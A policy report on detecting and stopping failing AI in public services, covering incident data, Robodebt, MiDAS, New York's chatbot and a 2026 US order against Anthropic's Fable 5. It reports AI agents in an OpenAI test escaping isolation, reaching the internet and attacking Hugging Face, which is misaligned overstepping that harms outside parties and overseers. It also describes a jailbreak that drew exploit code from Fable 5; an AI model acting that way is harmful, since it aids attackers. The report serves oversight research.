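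The proposal is sensible, but nobody has tested whether it works. Chakraborty coded the four documents alone and refined the idea in about six discussions with officials from two departments. Chakraborty acknowledges that this work provides no evidence that the proposal improves results.

Measuring a baseline is also slow. If staff check 100 decisions and find three errors, the true error rate could easily be anywhere from below 1% to above 8%. To measure it to within one percentage point, they would have to check about 1,100 decisions, which takes 11 weeks at 100 a week. At Anthropic's recent pace, a new version would arrive at about the time they finished. Departments should therefore set one standard for the service, such as no more than 3% errors, and hold each new version to it instead of measuring a new baseline each time.

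### What US law already allows

American agencies may not need new laws to do any of this. Ho and colleagues argue that Congress has already given them the duty and the authority to keep evaluating AI. The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 requires agencies to set goals, measure results and explain failures. The Evidence Act of 2018 requires them to plan studies of their important programmes. Procurement rules let agencies demand trials before a purchase and make contractors keep evidence that their services meet the agreed quality. A new administration can replace White House memoranda more easily than it can change these laws and rules.

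The procurement rules look the most useful for detecting a sudden failure. Performance reports are usually annual, and a randomised trial takes time to set up and run. A contract's quality-assurance plan could require weekly samples, access to logs and reruns of a test set after every update. Ho and colleagues want Congress or the White House to make any clause in a high-stakes AI contract unenforceable if it forbids testing. They describe a law school that nearly signed a contract barring it from any "test or review" of the AI it was buying.

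Agencies have made little use of these powers. Homeland Security reported 26 AI uses that affected people's rights in 2024, but its evaluation plan for 2025 did not mention AI. In its business case for a system that flags travellers and cargo as possible threats, the department reported beating every target, including those for uptime, drugs seized and travellers stopped from boarding, but it included no measure of how often the system was wrong. Treasury had more than 100,000 staff but fewer than five full-time evaluators. The law may allow agencies to check their systems, but the 17 hours a week of work still has to be funded.

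Nava Labs' *3 gaps in states' AI governance for public benefits* reports that state agencies usually test whether an AI tool works technically but often do not check whether it improves the benefits programme, for example by reducing wrongful denials. Nava sells such tools to states, so it has seen many of these projects but also has a financial interest in how states assess them.

### Which failures each approach would catch

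Local managers are well placed to catch large failures. If they checked 100 decisions a week, a rise in the error rate to 8% would show up in about two weeks. But their knowledge of the service is little help in detecting a rise from 3% to 4%, because 20 extra mistakes in 2,000 decisions are too few to notice in day-to-day work. Managers would also be checking their own results, and could lower the error count by marking borderline decisions as correct, so someone outside the office should recheck a few decisions each month.

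A standing body could detect small failures much sooner by combining figures from several departments. If an update raises the error rate from 3% to 4% in five departments that each check 100 decisions a week, one department would take about 20 weeks to collect the 1,985 decisions needed to detect the increase, while the body would take about four. This depends on the departments counting errors in the same way and sending in their figures every week, which none of the existing committees requires.

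The main difficulty for supporters of shorter programmes is that a model version can be replaced before its small faults are found. Even with a running total, a rise to 4% goes unnoticed for about 16 weeks on average. A department that changed models every ten weeks would often have replaced the model by then, without learning that it was worse. Comparing the old and new versions before each switch would work better, since checking 40 disagreements between them takes less than a day. But a comparison on old claims will not show drift caused by new rules or new kinds of claim, and that drift may carry over from each version to the next.

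## How often failing AI systems are stopped, and how long it takes

With weekly checks, a benefits office could learn within about two weeks that its AI had become much less accurate. Someone would then have to take the system out of use. In many past cases nobody did, or it happened only years after the harm became public.

The broadest evidence comes from *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), by a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel. The paper mainly develops a legal theory of interruption, but Perez also examined what, if anything, stopped the AI in more than a thousand incidents. The incidents come from the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's public catalogue of reported harms and near misses.

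### What stopped the AI in 1,213 incidents

The database held 1,480 incidents in May 2026, the earliest from 2003. Perez used 80 of them to develop his method and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify the other 1,400. He gave both models the same summary and up to eight reports for each incident, and neither had access to the other's answers. The models classified each incident by whether AI was central to the harm, what had stopped the system, and whether anyone could have stopped it. Perez resolved their disagreements using rules he had set beforehand, and judged many of the difficult cases himself. He excluded 187 incidents in which the AI was only incidental, leaving 1,213.

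In 972 of these, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 divide as follows.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, usually by the company responsible | 76 |
| An order from an agency or another part of the executive | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical stop built into the system | 32 |

Microsoft, for example, withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day in 2016 after it began producing racist posts. California suspended Pony.ai's permit to test driverless cars in 2021, and a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro in 2022. Built-in "kill switches", which get much of the attention in debates about AI safety, accounted for only 13% of the stops.

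The database contains only reported incidents, so the true share of failing systems left running is probably below 80%, though nobody knows by how much. If a manager notices a rising error rate and quietly pauses the system, journalists may have nothing to report. Half of the incidents also date from 2024 or later, and many involve deepfakes or misinformation, which are easier for the public to see than a mistake in a benefits office.

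Perez also defines a stop narrowly. In 2016 a security robot at a Californian shopping mall collided with a small child and continued its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez does not count this as a stop because the harm was already complete. That makes sense for a single collision, but in a service that makes 2,000 decisions a week, switching the AI off a few days after the first mistakes would prevent most of the later ones. A department may also want to know how often organisations withdraw a harmful system at all, but Perez does not give that figure.

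The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of incidents, but they would often have agreed by chance because both usually answered "nothing". Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Perez also checked 24 incidents on which the models had agreed and corrected five, so the two models sometimes made the same mistake. The error rate across the whole set is probably lower, because he had chosen difficult and high-stakes cases.

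These errors are unlikely to overturn the main result. When no other rule settled a disagreement between the models, Perez assumed a stop had occurred. The opposite assumption would raise the share of incidents without a stop from 80% to about 86%. Among the 677 incidents that both models classified identically, the share was about 83%. The bigger uncertainty is how many failures and successful pauses never reach the database.

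### Whether authority or technology was missing

Perez found that in 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody had a way to stop the system but did not use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but something needed for it was missing.

He then asked whether the 632 lacked technology or the legal or institutional authority to use technology that already existed.

| Type of harm | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
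|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| All | 506 | 126 | 80% |

A wrongly refused benefit is an economic harm, but the 92% in the top row is a poor guide to whether public services need a pause authority, because the economic category probably includes many deepfake scams. Perez told the models to treat harm from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as a lack of authority, because he thought the main thing missing was a legal duty to remove it. Claude cited this rule in 331 of the 506 cases it coded as lacking authority. Without those 331, authority was missing in 175 of the remaining 301 cases, or 58%, which is still a majority but a much smaller one.

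"Missing authority" often means that nobody could compel the owner to stop, even though the owner could have chosen to. The models had particular trouble distinguishing these cases from those in which someone ignored an available way to stop the system, and disagreed about 273 of the 972. Across all the incidents, they agreed on whether a stop was feasible only 60% of the time. The distinction matters less to a government deciding who should hold the power to pause, because in either case an owner may have been able to act and failed to. That counts against leaving the decision entirely to the organisation that runs the system.

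The more independently a system acted, the more often the technology to stop it was missing. Authority was missing for 87% of systems that only produced an output, compared with 14% of those that carried out several steps with little supervision. Perez warns that his classification of autonomy is the least reliable part of the study. If the pattern is real, a department that moves from a system that scores claims to an agent that processes them will need to check that it has the technical means to stop the agent, as well as decide who may do so.

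### Four government systems

Perez counted stops but did not measure how long they took. Four well-documented government failures allow a rough comparison, but they are too few and too prominent to show what is typical.

| | Robodebt, Australia | MiDAS, Michigan | MyCity chatbot, New York City | School attendance reports, England |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Simple automation | Simple automation | Generative AI | Machine learning, matching and fixed rules |
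| In use from | July 2015 | 2013 | September 2023 | 12 November 2025 |
| First credible warning | By the end of 2016 | By 2015 | 29 March 2024 | By 14 November 2025 |
| Who could have stopped it | The department and ministers | The state unemployment agency | The city's technology office and the mayor | The Department for Education |
| Stopped | November 2019 | 2015, for automatic fraud findings only | By 4 February 2026 | By 14 November 2025, then reissued |
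| Warning to stop | Nearly three years | Unclear | 22 months | Two days at most |
| Harm | A$1.73 billion of unlawful debts over the whole period | Thousands of wrong fraud findings | Wrong legal advice to an unknown number of people | Wrong figures and unsuitable comparisons |

The warnings are those that became public or that led to a change. Officials may have known of problems earlier.

Robodebt and MiDAS are useful for judging how officials respond once they know that an automated system is harming people. They are not evidence about how quickly modern AI goes wrong, because both applied fixed rules and did not learn from data.

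### Officials who carried on

Robodebt was an Australian scheme for recovering supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. It relied heavily on "income averaging", according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by the country's financial regulator. Averaging spreads a person's income for the year evenly over every fortnight. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost their job and correctly claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging would show an income of A$1,000 in all 26 fortnights, including the 13 when they earned nothing. The system would then calculate that they had claimed too much.

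This method was wrong from the first day, so a monitoring chart might never have shown a rise in errors. But anyone who understood the arithmetic could have seen the fault in a single case.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, found that the scheme was already under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. The government continued it for almost three more years, until November 2019, when it announced that it would no longer raise debts solely from averaged income. The first warnings may have come earlier. The Australian Government's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* accuses ministers of dismissing concerns from victims, public servants and legal experts for almost five years, though this is a Labor government describing its Liberal predecessor.

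The Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion of unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people over four and a half years, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. If it raised debts at a steady rate, about A$1.1 billion of them came after 2016.

The people running Robodebt had the evidence and authority to stop it but were unwilling to. Outsiders who were willing lacked the power. Community Legal Centres Australia points out in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that the scheme stayed in place despite inquiries by several oversight agencies and repeated tribunal rulings against income averaging. A person who won at the tribunal could escape a debt, but the department kept sending the same kind of demand to other people.

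Of the four cases, Robodebt is the strongest argument for a standing body that can order a pause. It also shows that such a body would have to be independent of the ministers responsible for the scheme. The Royal Commission's overview, reproduced in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), treats Robodebt as an example of a policy that makes life on social security unpleasant. If ministers saw the harm as partly intended, they would probably have overruled a local manager who paused the scheme, or a review body that answered to them.

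Perez classifies Robodebt as a court stop, but the government had already stopped raising debts by income averaging when the Federal Court set aside one woman's debt on 27 November 2019. The approaching judgment may well have prompted the government's decision. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero all debts that depended wholly or partly on averaging, so the repair continued for months after it stopped using the method.

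New York City's MyCity chatbot was supposed to give business owners reliable information about city rules. On 29 March 2024, the news organisations The Markup and THE CITY reported that it was telling businesses they could take workers' tips and refuse cash, both of which are illegal. Four days later, Mayor Eric Adams said it would stay online while staff fixed the problems, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024). The city told users not to treat the answers as professional advice, but when a reporter asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it said yes.

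The mayor's chief adviser compared the chatbot to MapQuest, an early online map service that had made mistakes and then improved. Julia Stoyanovich, a researcher at New York University, called the decision to leave the chatbot online "reckless and irresponsible", according to NYU Tandon's *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*. Nobody could have used the MapQuest comparison to defend Robodebt's arithmetic, because the same sum will give the same wrong answer next year. Officials can always hope that the next version of a generative AI system will be better, and they may be right, but that gives them a reason to put off a pause indefinitely unless they say how much it must improve and by when.

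A year after the first reports, the city expanded the chatbot to cover general city services. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that it was still unreliable in 2025. When auditors asked the same question twice, the chatbot could refuse the first time and give a detailed answer the second. In July and August, 50 of the 70 people who rated an answer gave it a thumbs down.

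The technology office replied that only about 2.25% of feedback was negative. It had apparently divided the complaints by all of the more than 2,200 questions asked, counting everyone who gave no rating as satisfied. It also claimed accuracy above 95%. The auditors calculated that the system correctly answered between 84.8% and 92.7% of all questions asked in August. At about 1,100 questions a month, roughly 80 to 170 people a month would have received a wrong answer or none. Managers who check their own system can also choose how to measure its performance.

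The comptroller, the city's independent chief financial watchdog, examined the chatbot in detail and found it unreliable. The comptroller made seven recommendations, including structured tests of the chatbot and a review of whether to continue, change or end the whole MyCity project. The office criticised in the audit disagreed with all seven and still had the power to decide what to do.

A month later, a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, decided to end the chatbot while looking for ways to close a $12 billion budget gap. He called it "functionally unusable" and said it had cost about half a million dollars. A member of his transition team had read the journalists' reports and suggested the cut, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). The chatbot was offline by 4 February 2026. The evidence from 2024 contributed to the shutdown only once it reached someone who had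 the authority to act and no reason to defend the project.

As with Robodebt, the officials in charge were unwilling to stop the system, which again favours a decision-maker outside the programme. The case also lends some support to shorter programmes. The chatbot stayed in "beta", or public testing, for more than two years, and officials told the auditors they had no plans to take it out. A six-month limit would have expired in March 2024, the month the errors became public. But the officials in charge might have renewed it, since that same month the city's commissioner for small businesses told a panel that the chatbot had "garnered trust".

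In both cases, stopping the system took longer than finding its faults. Journalists exposed the chatbot's errors about six months after its launch, and the city took another 22 months to remove it. Robodebt ran for about 18 months before the end of 2016 and for nearly three years afterwards.

### A stop that did not repair the damage

Michigan used a computer system called MiDAS to handle unemployment insurance. For about two years, the system also decided by itself whether some claimants had committed fraud. A state review that became public in December 2016 found that 93% of those decisions were wrong (Associated Press, 2017).

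The agency had stopped making fraud findings this way in 2015, but the people it had accused waited much longer for corrections. In May 2017 it was still reviewing about 28,000 fraud cases from 2013 to 2015 and expected to finish by the end of July, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). It had reversed 47.5% of the cases it had reviewed that year. At that rate, about 13,300 of the 28,000 findings would be wrong. Someone accused in 2013 could have waited more than three and a half years for a correction. The error rate was probably lower for these cases because staff had taken part in more of the decisions. If so, nearly half the findings were wrong even with more human involvement.

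Michigan also had a financial reason not to examine MiDAS's fraud findings closely. A state fund that received penalties and interest from people accused of fraud grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public (2016). The legislature had just taken $10 million from the fund to help balance the budget. MiDAS cannot explain all of the fund's growth, because the comparison starts two years before the system's first fraud findings. Sander Levin, a member of Congress from Michigan, wanted the state to re-examine every fraud finding itself instead of waiting for claimants to force it to.

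The agency had the authority to stop the automatic findings and eventually did, which is some support for local control. The case for outside review is stronger when it comes to correcting the wrong findings. A state that keeps the penalties should not be the only judge of whether its accusations were correct, and claimants who had already lost money were in a poor position to challenge them one at a time. A standing outside body could have ordered a check of a few hundred findings, though with an error rate of 93%, even 20 would have shown that something was badly wrong.

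Michigan paused one function and kept the rest of the system. Eight years later, in December 2023, the state was still planning to replace the system, which it called "antiquated" (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues*, 2023). A partial pause can quickly remove the worst danger while people keep receiving payments. It can also remove much of the pressure to replace the system, causing the delay that shorter programmes are meant to prevent.

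### A stop within two days

England's Department for Education acted much faster. On Wednesday 12 November 2025, it announced in *Education Secretary sets roadmap to improve attendance levels* that every school would get a report with an AI-powered target for improving attendance and the names of better-performing schools in similar circumstances to learn from. By Friday, headteachers had noticed wrong figures and strange comparisons, and the department confirmed that the reports were down, according to Schools Week's *‘Embarrassing’: AI attendance reports suspended days after launch*. The department gave no reason, but the timing suggests that the complaints were at least part of it.

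The Department for Education's *Attendance reports using similar schools*, published two weeks after the suspension, describes reports built with a statistical model rather than written by a chatbot. The model works out which factors most affect attendance. A second calculation uses those factors to find the 20 most similar schools, and fixed rules then pick out areas for improvement. The minister Bailey (2025) told Parliament in *Pupils* that a school's target partly depends on how its attendance in the previous year compared with that of similar schools.

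The official description does not quite match the reports that schools received. According to the description, schools are not told which schools they are compared with, but the November reports named some. It also describes a model trained only on data from secondary school pupils, yet at least one junior school got a report. The description may therefore be of an earlier version. A reviewer trying to find the fault would first have had to establish which system was in use.

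Headteachers could see at once that a figure was wrong because they had their own attendance records, whereas someone refused a benefit usually has no record to check the decision against. Suspending the reports also did little harm. Schools Week's *AI to set minimum attendance targets for all schools* reports that the department described the first year's targets as indicative and did not plan to publish them or share them with Ofsted, the schools inspectorate. No pupil lost a place or a payment while the reports were unavailable.

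The case supports local control, since the department had the evidence and authority to act and was willing to do so without an outside body forcing it. But it was an easy test, because pausing a report that schools can do without for a week is much less disruptive than pausing a system that decides thousands of claims.

The department was less careful when it reissued the reports. Schools Week's *Leaders still facing problems with AI attendance reports* found that some new versions told schools to learn from themselves, while others named no schools to learn from. Nigel Attwood, a headteacher in Birmingham who had complained about wrong attendance figures in his first report, said the new ones were wrong too. Sir Kevan Collins, a senior adviser on the department's board, told teachers that "no model is perfect" and that the first year was a test.

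According to its official description, the department checks that each release broadly agrees with published statistics and looks at schools with unusually high or low attendance. Neither check would reveal that the system had listed a school as its own example. An outside reviewer with a list of the original complaints could have checked the new reports for the same problems, probably in a day or two. The department now issues the reports every term, and the target runs to the end of the 2028 to 2029 school year, according to the Department for Education's *Monitor your school attendance*.

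## Emergency orders: who may issue them, on what evidence, and with what appeal

Robodebt and the New York chatbot stayed in use because nobody overruled the officials defending them. An emergency order can overrule such officials immediately. But it can also stop a system that works well, on weak evidence, before anyone affected can object.

In June 2026 the US government issued an emergency order against two of Anthropic's models. Because the order applied to the supplier, every service that used the models lost access to them at the same time, regardless of how well the service was working.

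### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend computer systems. Fable 5's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) says that Amazon's chief executive reportedly passed the findings to the Treasury Secretary.

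At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national, including its own staff, use either of two of its models anywhere in the world. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed on.

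Bloomberg also reports that Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department three days later. On 26 June a second letter allowed approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5 remained off. *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (Maldonado, 2026) puts the number of approved organisations at about 100, all in the United States. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

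By then Anthropic was working with the government on a new classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. A department that used Fable 5 to write software therefore got back a slightly different product and had reason to test it again.

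The order also took Mythos 5 away from parts of the US government. Some analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA) lost access, although the agency may have kept earlier versions, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). Ten days before the order, the president had made the NSA's director responsible for deciding which models' hacking abilities call for special handling.

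The effect on public services is harder to establish. According to Maldonado, British lawmakers noted that hospitals were using Fable 5 when it became unavailable. But when the House of Lords discussed the case on 16 June, members raised only a general worry about dependence on US companies in health, education and security. Fable 5 had been public for three days, so few services can have relied on it. The same order would have done far more damage if hospitals had been using the model for a year.

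British politicians drew that lesson quickly. In July a House of Commons committee warned that the country might be unable to count even on its allies for access to AI, according to Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). The committee also feared that British scientists could lose key technologies "at a whim", as Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026) reported.

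### How dangerous the jailbreak was

David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, gave the fullest version of the government's case, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises. Sacks said a trusted partner had shown that the jailbreak could help someone operate a cyber weapon. He said officials used export controls as a last resort, after Anthropic refused their request to fix the fault or withdraw the model.

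Anthropic disputed nearly all of this in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company had seen the technique find a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known. It argued that a general rule of recalling models over such narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly every new release in the industry, since no developer can yet make a model impossible to jailbreak.

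Anthropic later tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight that it named, including its own small model Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If so, switching off Fable 5 kept very little from attackers. But the tests covered only the results in the report, and someone else might have used the technique to get more. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of Mythos's special abilities, but it made that assessment while trying to get its product back.

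Some independent testing was done, but it does not settle the matter. Anthropic reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's own AI testing body, judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. But one member of the House of Lords said that Britain's AI Security Institute had found ways around the safeguards before the launch and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. Both could be true, because strong safeguards may still have gaps. Another member defended the order as an urgent response to a security flaw, made with the legislation available.

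Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's export-control bureau, told a congressional hearing in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He also confirmed that no other department had formally reviewed the order, and said the law did not require one to, according to S&P Global (2026). The government has not published its risk evaluation, so outsiders cannot tell whether the danger justified a worldwide shutdown.

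An episode from June shows why written evidence matters. Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. A US official later told a journalist that Warner had misunderstood and that the work was part of an authorised test of internal networks, Defense One reports. If someone had used Warner's account to justify an emergency order, nobody could have checked it against a document.

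### Whether using a model counts as an export

Commerce acted quickly by sending an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to specific buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). It had not previously applied one to every foreign national in the world.

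The letter gave two legal grounds. The first was a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a rule about goods that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for the second ground, but finds no precedent for using that rule against people from every country.

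Commerce also had to treat using a model as exporting it. A person who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer, but the model stays on a server. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had told companies that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

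Rozenshtein still considered the government's theory plausible. Export law covers information needed to develop or use controlled items, and a model's answer could contain such information. After Bloomberg published the letter, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replied that Lutnick had restricted the models as a whole and named no dangerous answers or controlled items.

No court decided who was right. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with staff in Canada that had used Fable 5, sued on 23 June to have the order cancelled, according to The Next Web (2026). Access returned eight days later. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) records that Legion then dropped the case. An emergency order can do most of its damage and expire before a judge rules on it, so the government can make the same legal argument next time.

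### The GPT-5.6 delay and Executive Order 14409

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was delayed at the same time without any order. The US government asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI did so under protest on 26 June, and the general release followed on 9 July. According to Perez, the law professor who studied how often AI systems are stopped, the government was relying on voluntary agreements. Axios reports that OpenAI called the government's reviews unsustainable.

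The delay of about two weeks to GPT-5.6 didn't interrupt anyone's work, because nobody had yet built a service on it. A government that has doubts about a model can act with much less disruption before release than after, but it needs to see the model early enough. Officials had that chance with Fable 5, which Anthropic says they helped test in the weeks before its launch.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June to give the government early access to advanced AI models. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary arrangement. Developers could let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. Secret tests of hacking ability would determine which models qualify.

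Executive Order 14409 specifically does not authorise compulsory licences or government approval for new models. It also leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact and creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. The order therefore neither authorised the letter to Anthropic nor prevented it.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a voluntary scheme can fail if an important developer refuses to take part. Kessler told Congress that companies which skip the process now know that his bureau has "tools at our disposal". This makes refusal less likely, but a scheme that companies join to avoid an export order is voluntary only in form. Many details of the process were still confidential in August, according to Tucker's *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (2026).

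The process would also do little to help a benefits office, because a model with ordinary hacking skills could pass every test and still misread a claim form.

### The European Union's ladder

The EU's AI Act divides the power to stop AI among several bodies. The first three steps in the table concern high-risk AI systems, including those that help public authorities decide who gets welfare benefits. The last three concern general-purpose models, such as Fable 5, which many systems may depend on.

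| Step | Article | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend use of a system that may be dangerous | 26(5) | The organisation using it | Must notify the supplier and regulator without undue delay |
| Report a serious incident | 73 | The supplier | 15 days, or 10 after a death and 2 for the most widespread or disruptive incidents |
| Order a fix, withdrawal or recall of the system | 79 | The national regulator | The company has at most 15 working days to comply |
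| Raise an alert about a model | 90 | The scientific panel of independent experts | None |
| Evaluate the model | 92 | The European Commission | None |
| Require safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | 93 | The European Commission | None fixed in advance |

The regulator has seven days to respond to a report of a serious incident. In the benefits example, a supplier that took 15 days to report the failure and a regulator that took another seven to respond would allow about 300 extra wrong decisions. Article 26(5) matters more because it requires the office itself to stop using the system without waiting for either. That duty still depends on officials recognising and admitting the danger, which the people in charge of Robodebt and the New York chatbot were unwilling to do.

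For general-purpose models, the scientific panel may send the Commission a reasoned alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission can then demand access to the model and bring in independent experts to test it. If they find a serious risk, the Commission may ask the developer to restrict or recall the model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

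The developer has more protection under the EU procedure than Anthropic had. The Commission must state the exact grounds for its decision and explain how to challenge it. It must normally give the developer at least ten working days to reply before it decides. In an emergency it may act without hearing the developer first, but it must then hear the developer as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

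The Commission could not use its enforcement powers over general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, a month after Fable 5 returned. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems in areas such as welfare from August 2026 to December 2027, and systems that public authorities already use may have until August 2030 to comply. So if a European benefits office's AI begins to fail this winter, the Act will not yet require the office to suspend it.

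### Perez's four questions

Perez argues that a kill switch is useless until a government has decided who may use it and why. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator near Boston, his shirt tightened around his throat, and he died ten days later. Anyone was allowed to press the marked stop button, but people walked past for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator.

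Perez would ask four questions about any arrangement for stopping a technology. The table applies them to the order against Anthropic and to the escalation protocol described earlier for the benefits service.

| Question | Order of 12 June | Benefits service |
|---|---|---|
| What can be stopped? | Both models, but only for everyone at once | All of the AI's work, or only its refusals |
| Who may stop it? | The Commerce Secretary, on a disputed reading of the law | The manager, then an outside duty officer |
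| On what evidence? | An unpublished assessment of a jailbreak | Eight errors in 100 checked decisions |
| Whose knowledge counts? | Commerce and Anthropic disagreed | Staff who recheck decisions, and the manager on urgent cases |

Commerce wanted to exclude foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no way to exclude only them, so the order led to a shutdown for all users. Officials could have learned of this limit by asking before they set the terms.

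Some technologies are also dangerous to stop. Switching off a chemical plant abruptly can cause the leak its operators fear, so the law requires an orderly shutdown. Halting one train can disrupt a whole railway. Halting a general-purpose model can likewise disrupt the services that depend on it, and the official who orders the halt may not know which services those are.

Perez also surveyed forty sets of AI rules and guidelines from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping AI. None fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what evidence people must preserve, or when the system may start again. South Korea has an emergency shutdown for information services, but it operates only when an agency requests it. No American law written specifically for AI gives anyone the power to halt a system in use.

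Perez's criticism of the EU is only partly fair. He objects that the AI Act does not specify who may order a suspension or on what evidence. That is true inside a public body, since Article 26(5) places the duty to suspend on the organisation without naming an official. But Article 79 lets national regulators order a company to act. His criticism that the Act lacks clear conditions for restarting a suspended system is better founded.

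He proposes reforms in two layers. The first would make it easier to stop a dangerous system. Companies would have to keep the ability to halt an AI agent at every possible point, such as the model, the tools it uses and the cloud service that runs it. Governments would get an emergency power to order a halt at the infrastructure level, and regulators and independent testers would have an enforceable right to see the evidence. He assumes that a stop will sometimes fail, so the second layer would add backup ways to stop the system, measures to contain the harm, and ways to work without AI.

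The infrastructure power is the most debatable part because an order to a cloud provider could also cut off systems that were working properly, which would make it even blunter than the order to Anthropic. Perez recognises this danger and wants the law to weigh the risk of stopping too much against the risk of stopping too little.

A case from July shows why he still wants several ways to intervene. During an internal OpenAI test, about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. About 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. If OpenAI had been the only one able to stop the agents, the attack might have continued for those four days.

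That month, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, order leading AI developers to add ways to slow, suspend or shut down their systems, according to an opinion article in CyberScoop that doubts whether such switches would work. Congress had not passed the bill by early October, when Perez published his survey. The bill deals with the technical side of his first question. To prevent another dispute like the one over Fable 5, a law would also have to settle what evidence justifies using the switch and how a developer could appeal.

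### How a court treated a blanket halt

American judges have considered what a government must show when it quickly stops a whole industry. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 people and started a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. On 28 May the Interior Department suspended new drilling in water deeper than 500 feet for six months. Hornbeck Offshore Services, which ran supply ships for the rigs, sued along with other companies.

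In *Hornbeck v. Salazar*, a federal judge blocked the suspension on 22 June. He accepted that the disaster was grave, but found that the department had not explained why one rig's failure made every rig in deep water an immediate danger. He also found that it had not justified the 500-foot limit or properly considered narrower measures. The department's report also wrongly implied that outside experts had endorsed the suspension, when they had reviewed only the report's safety recommendations.

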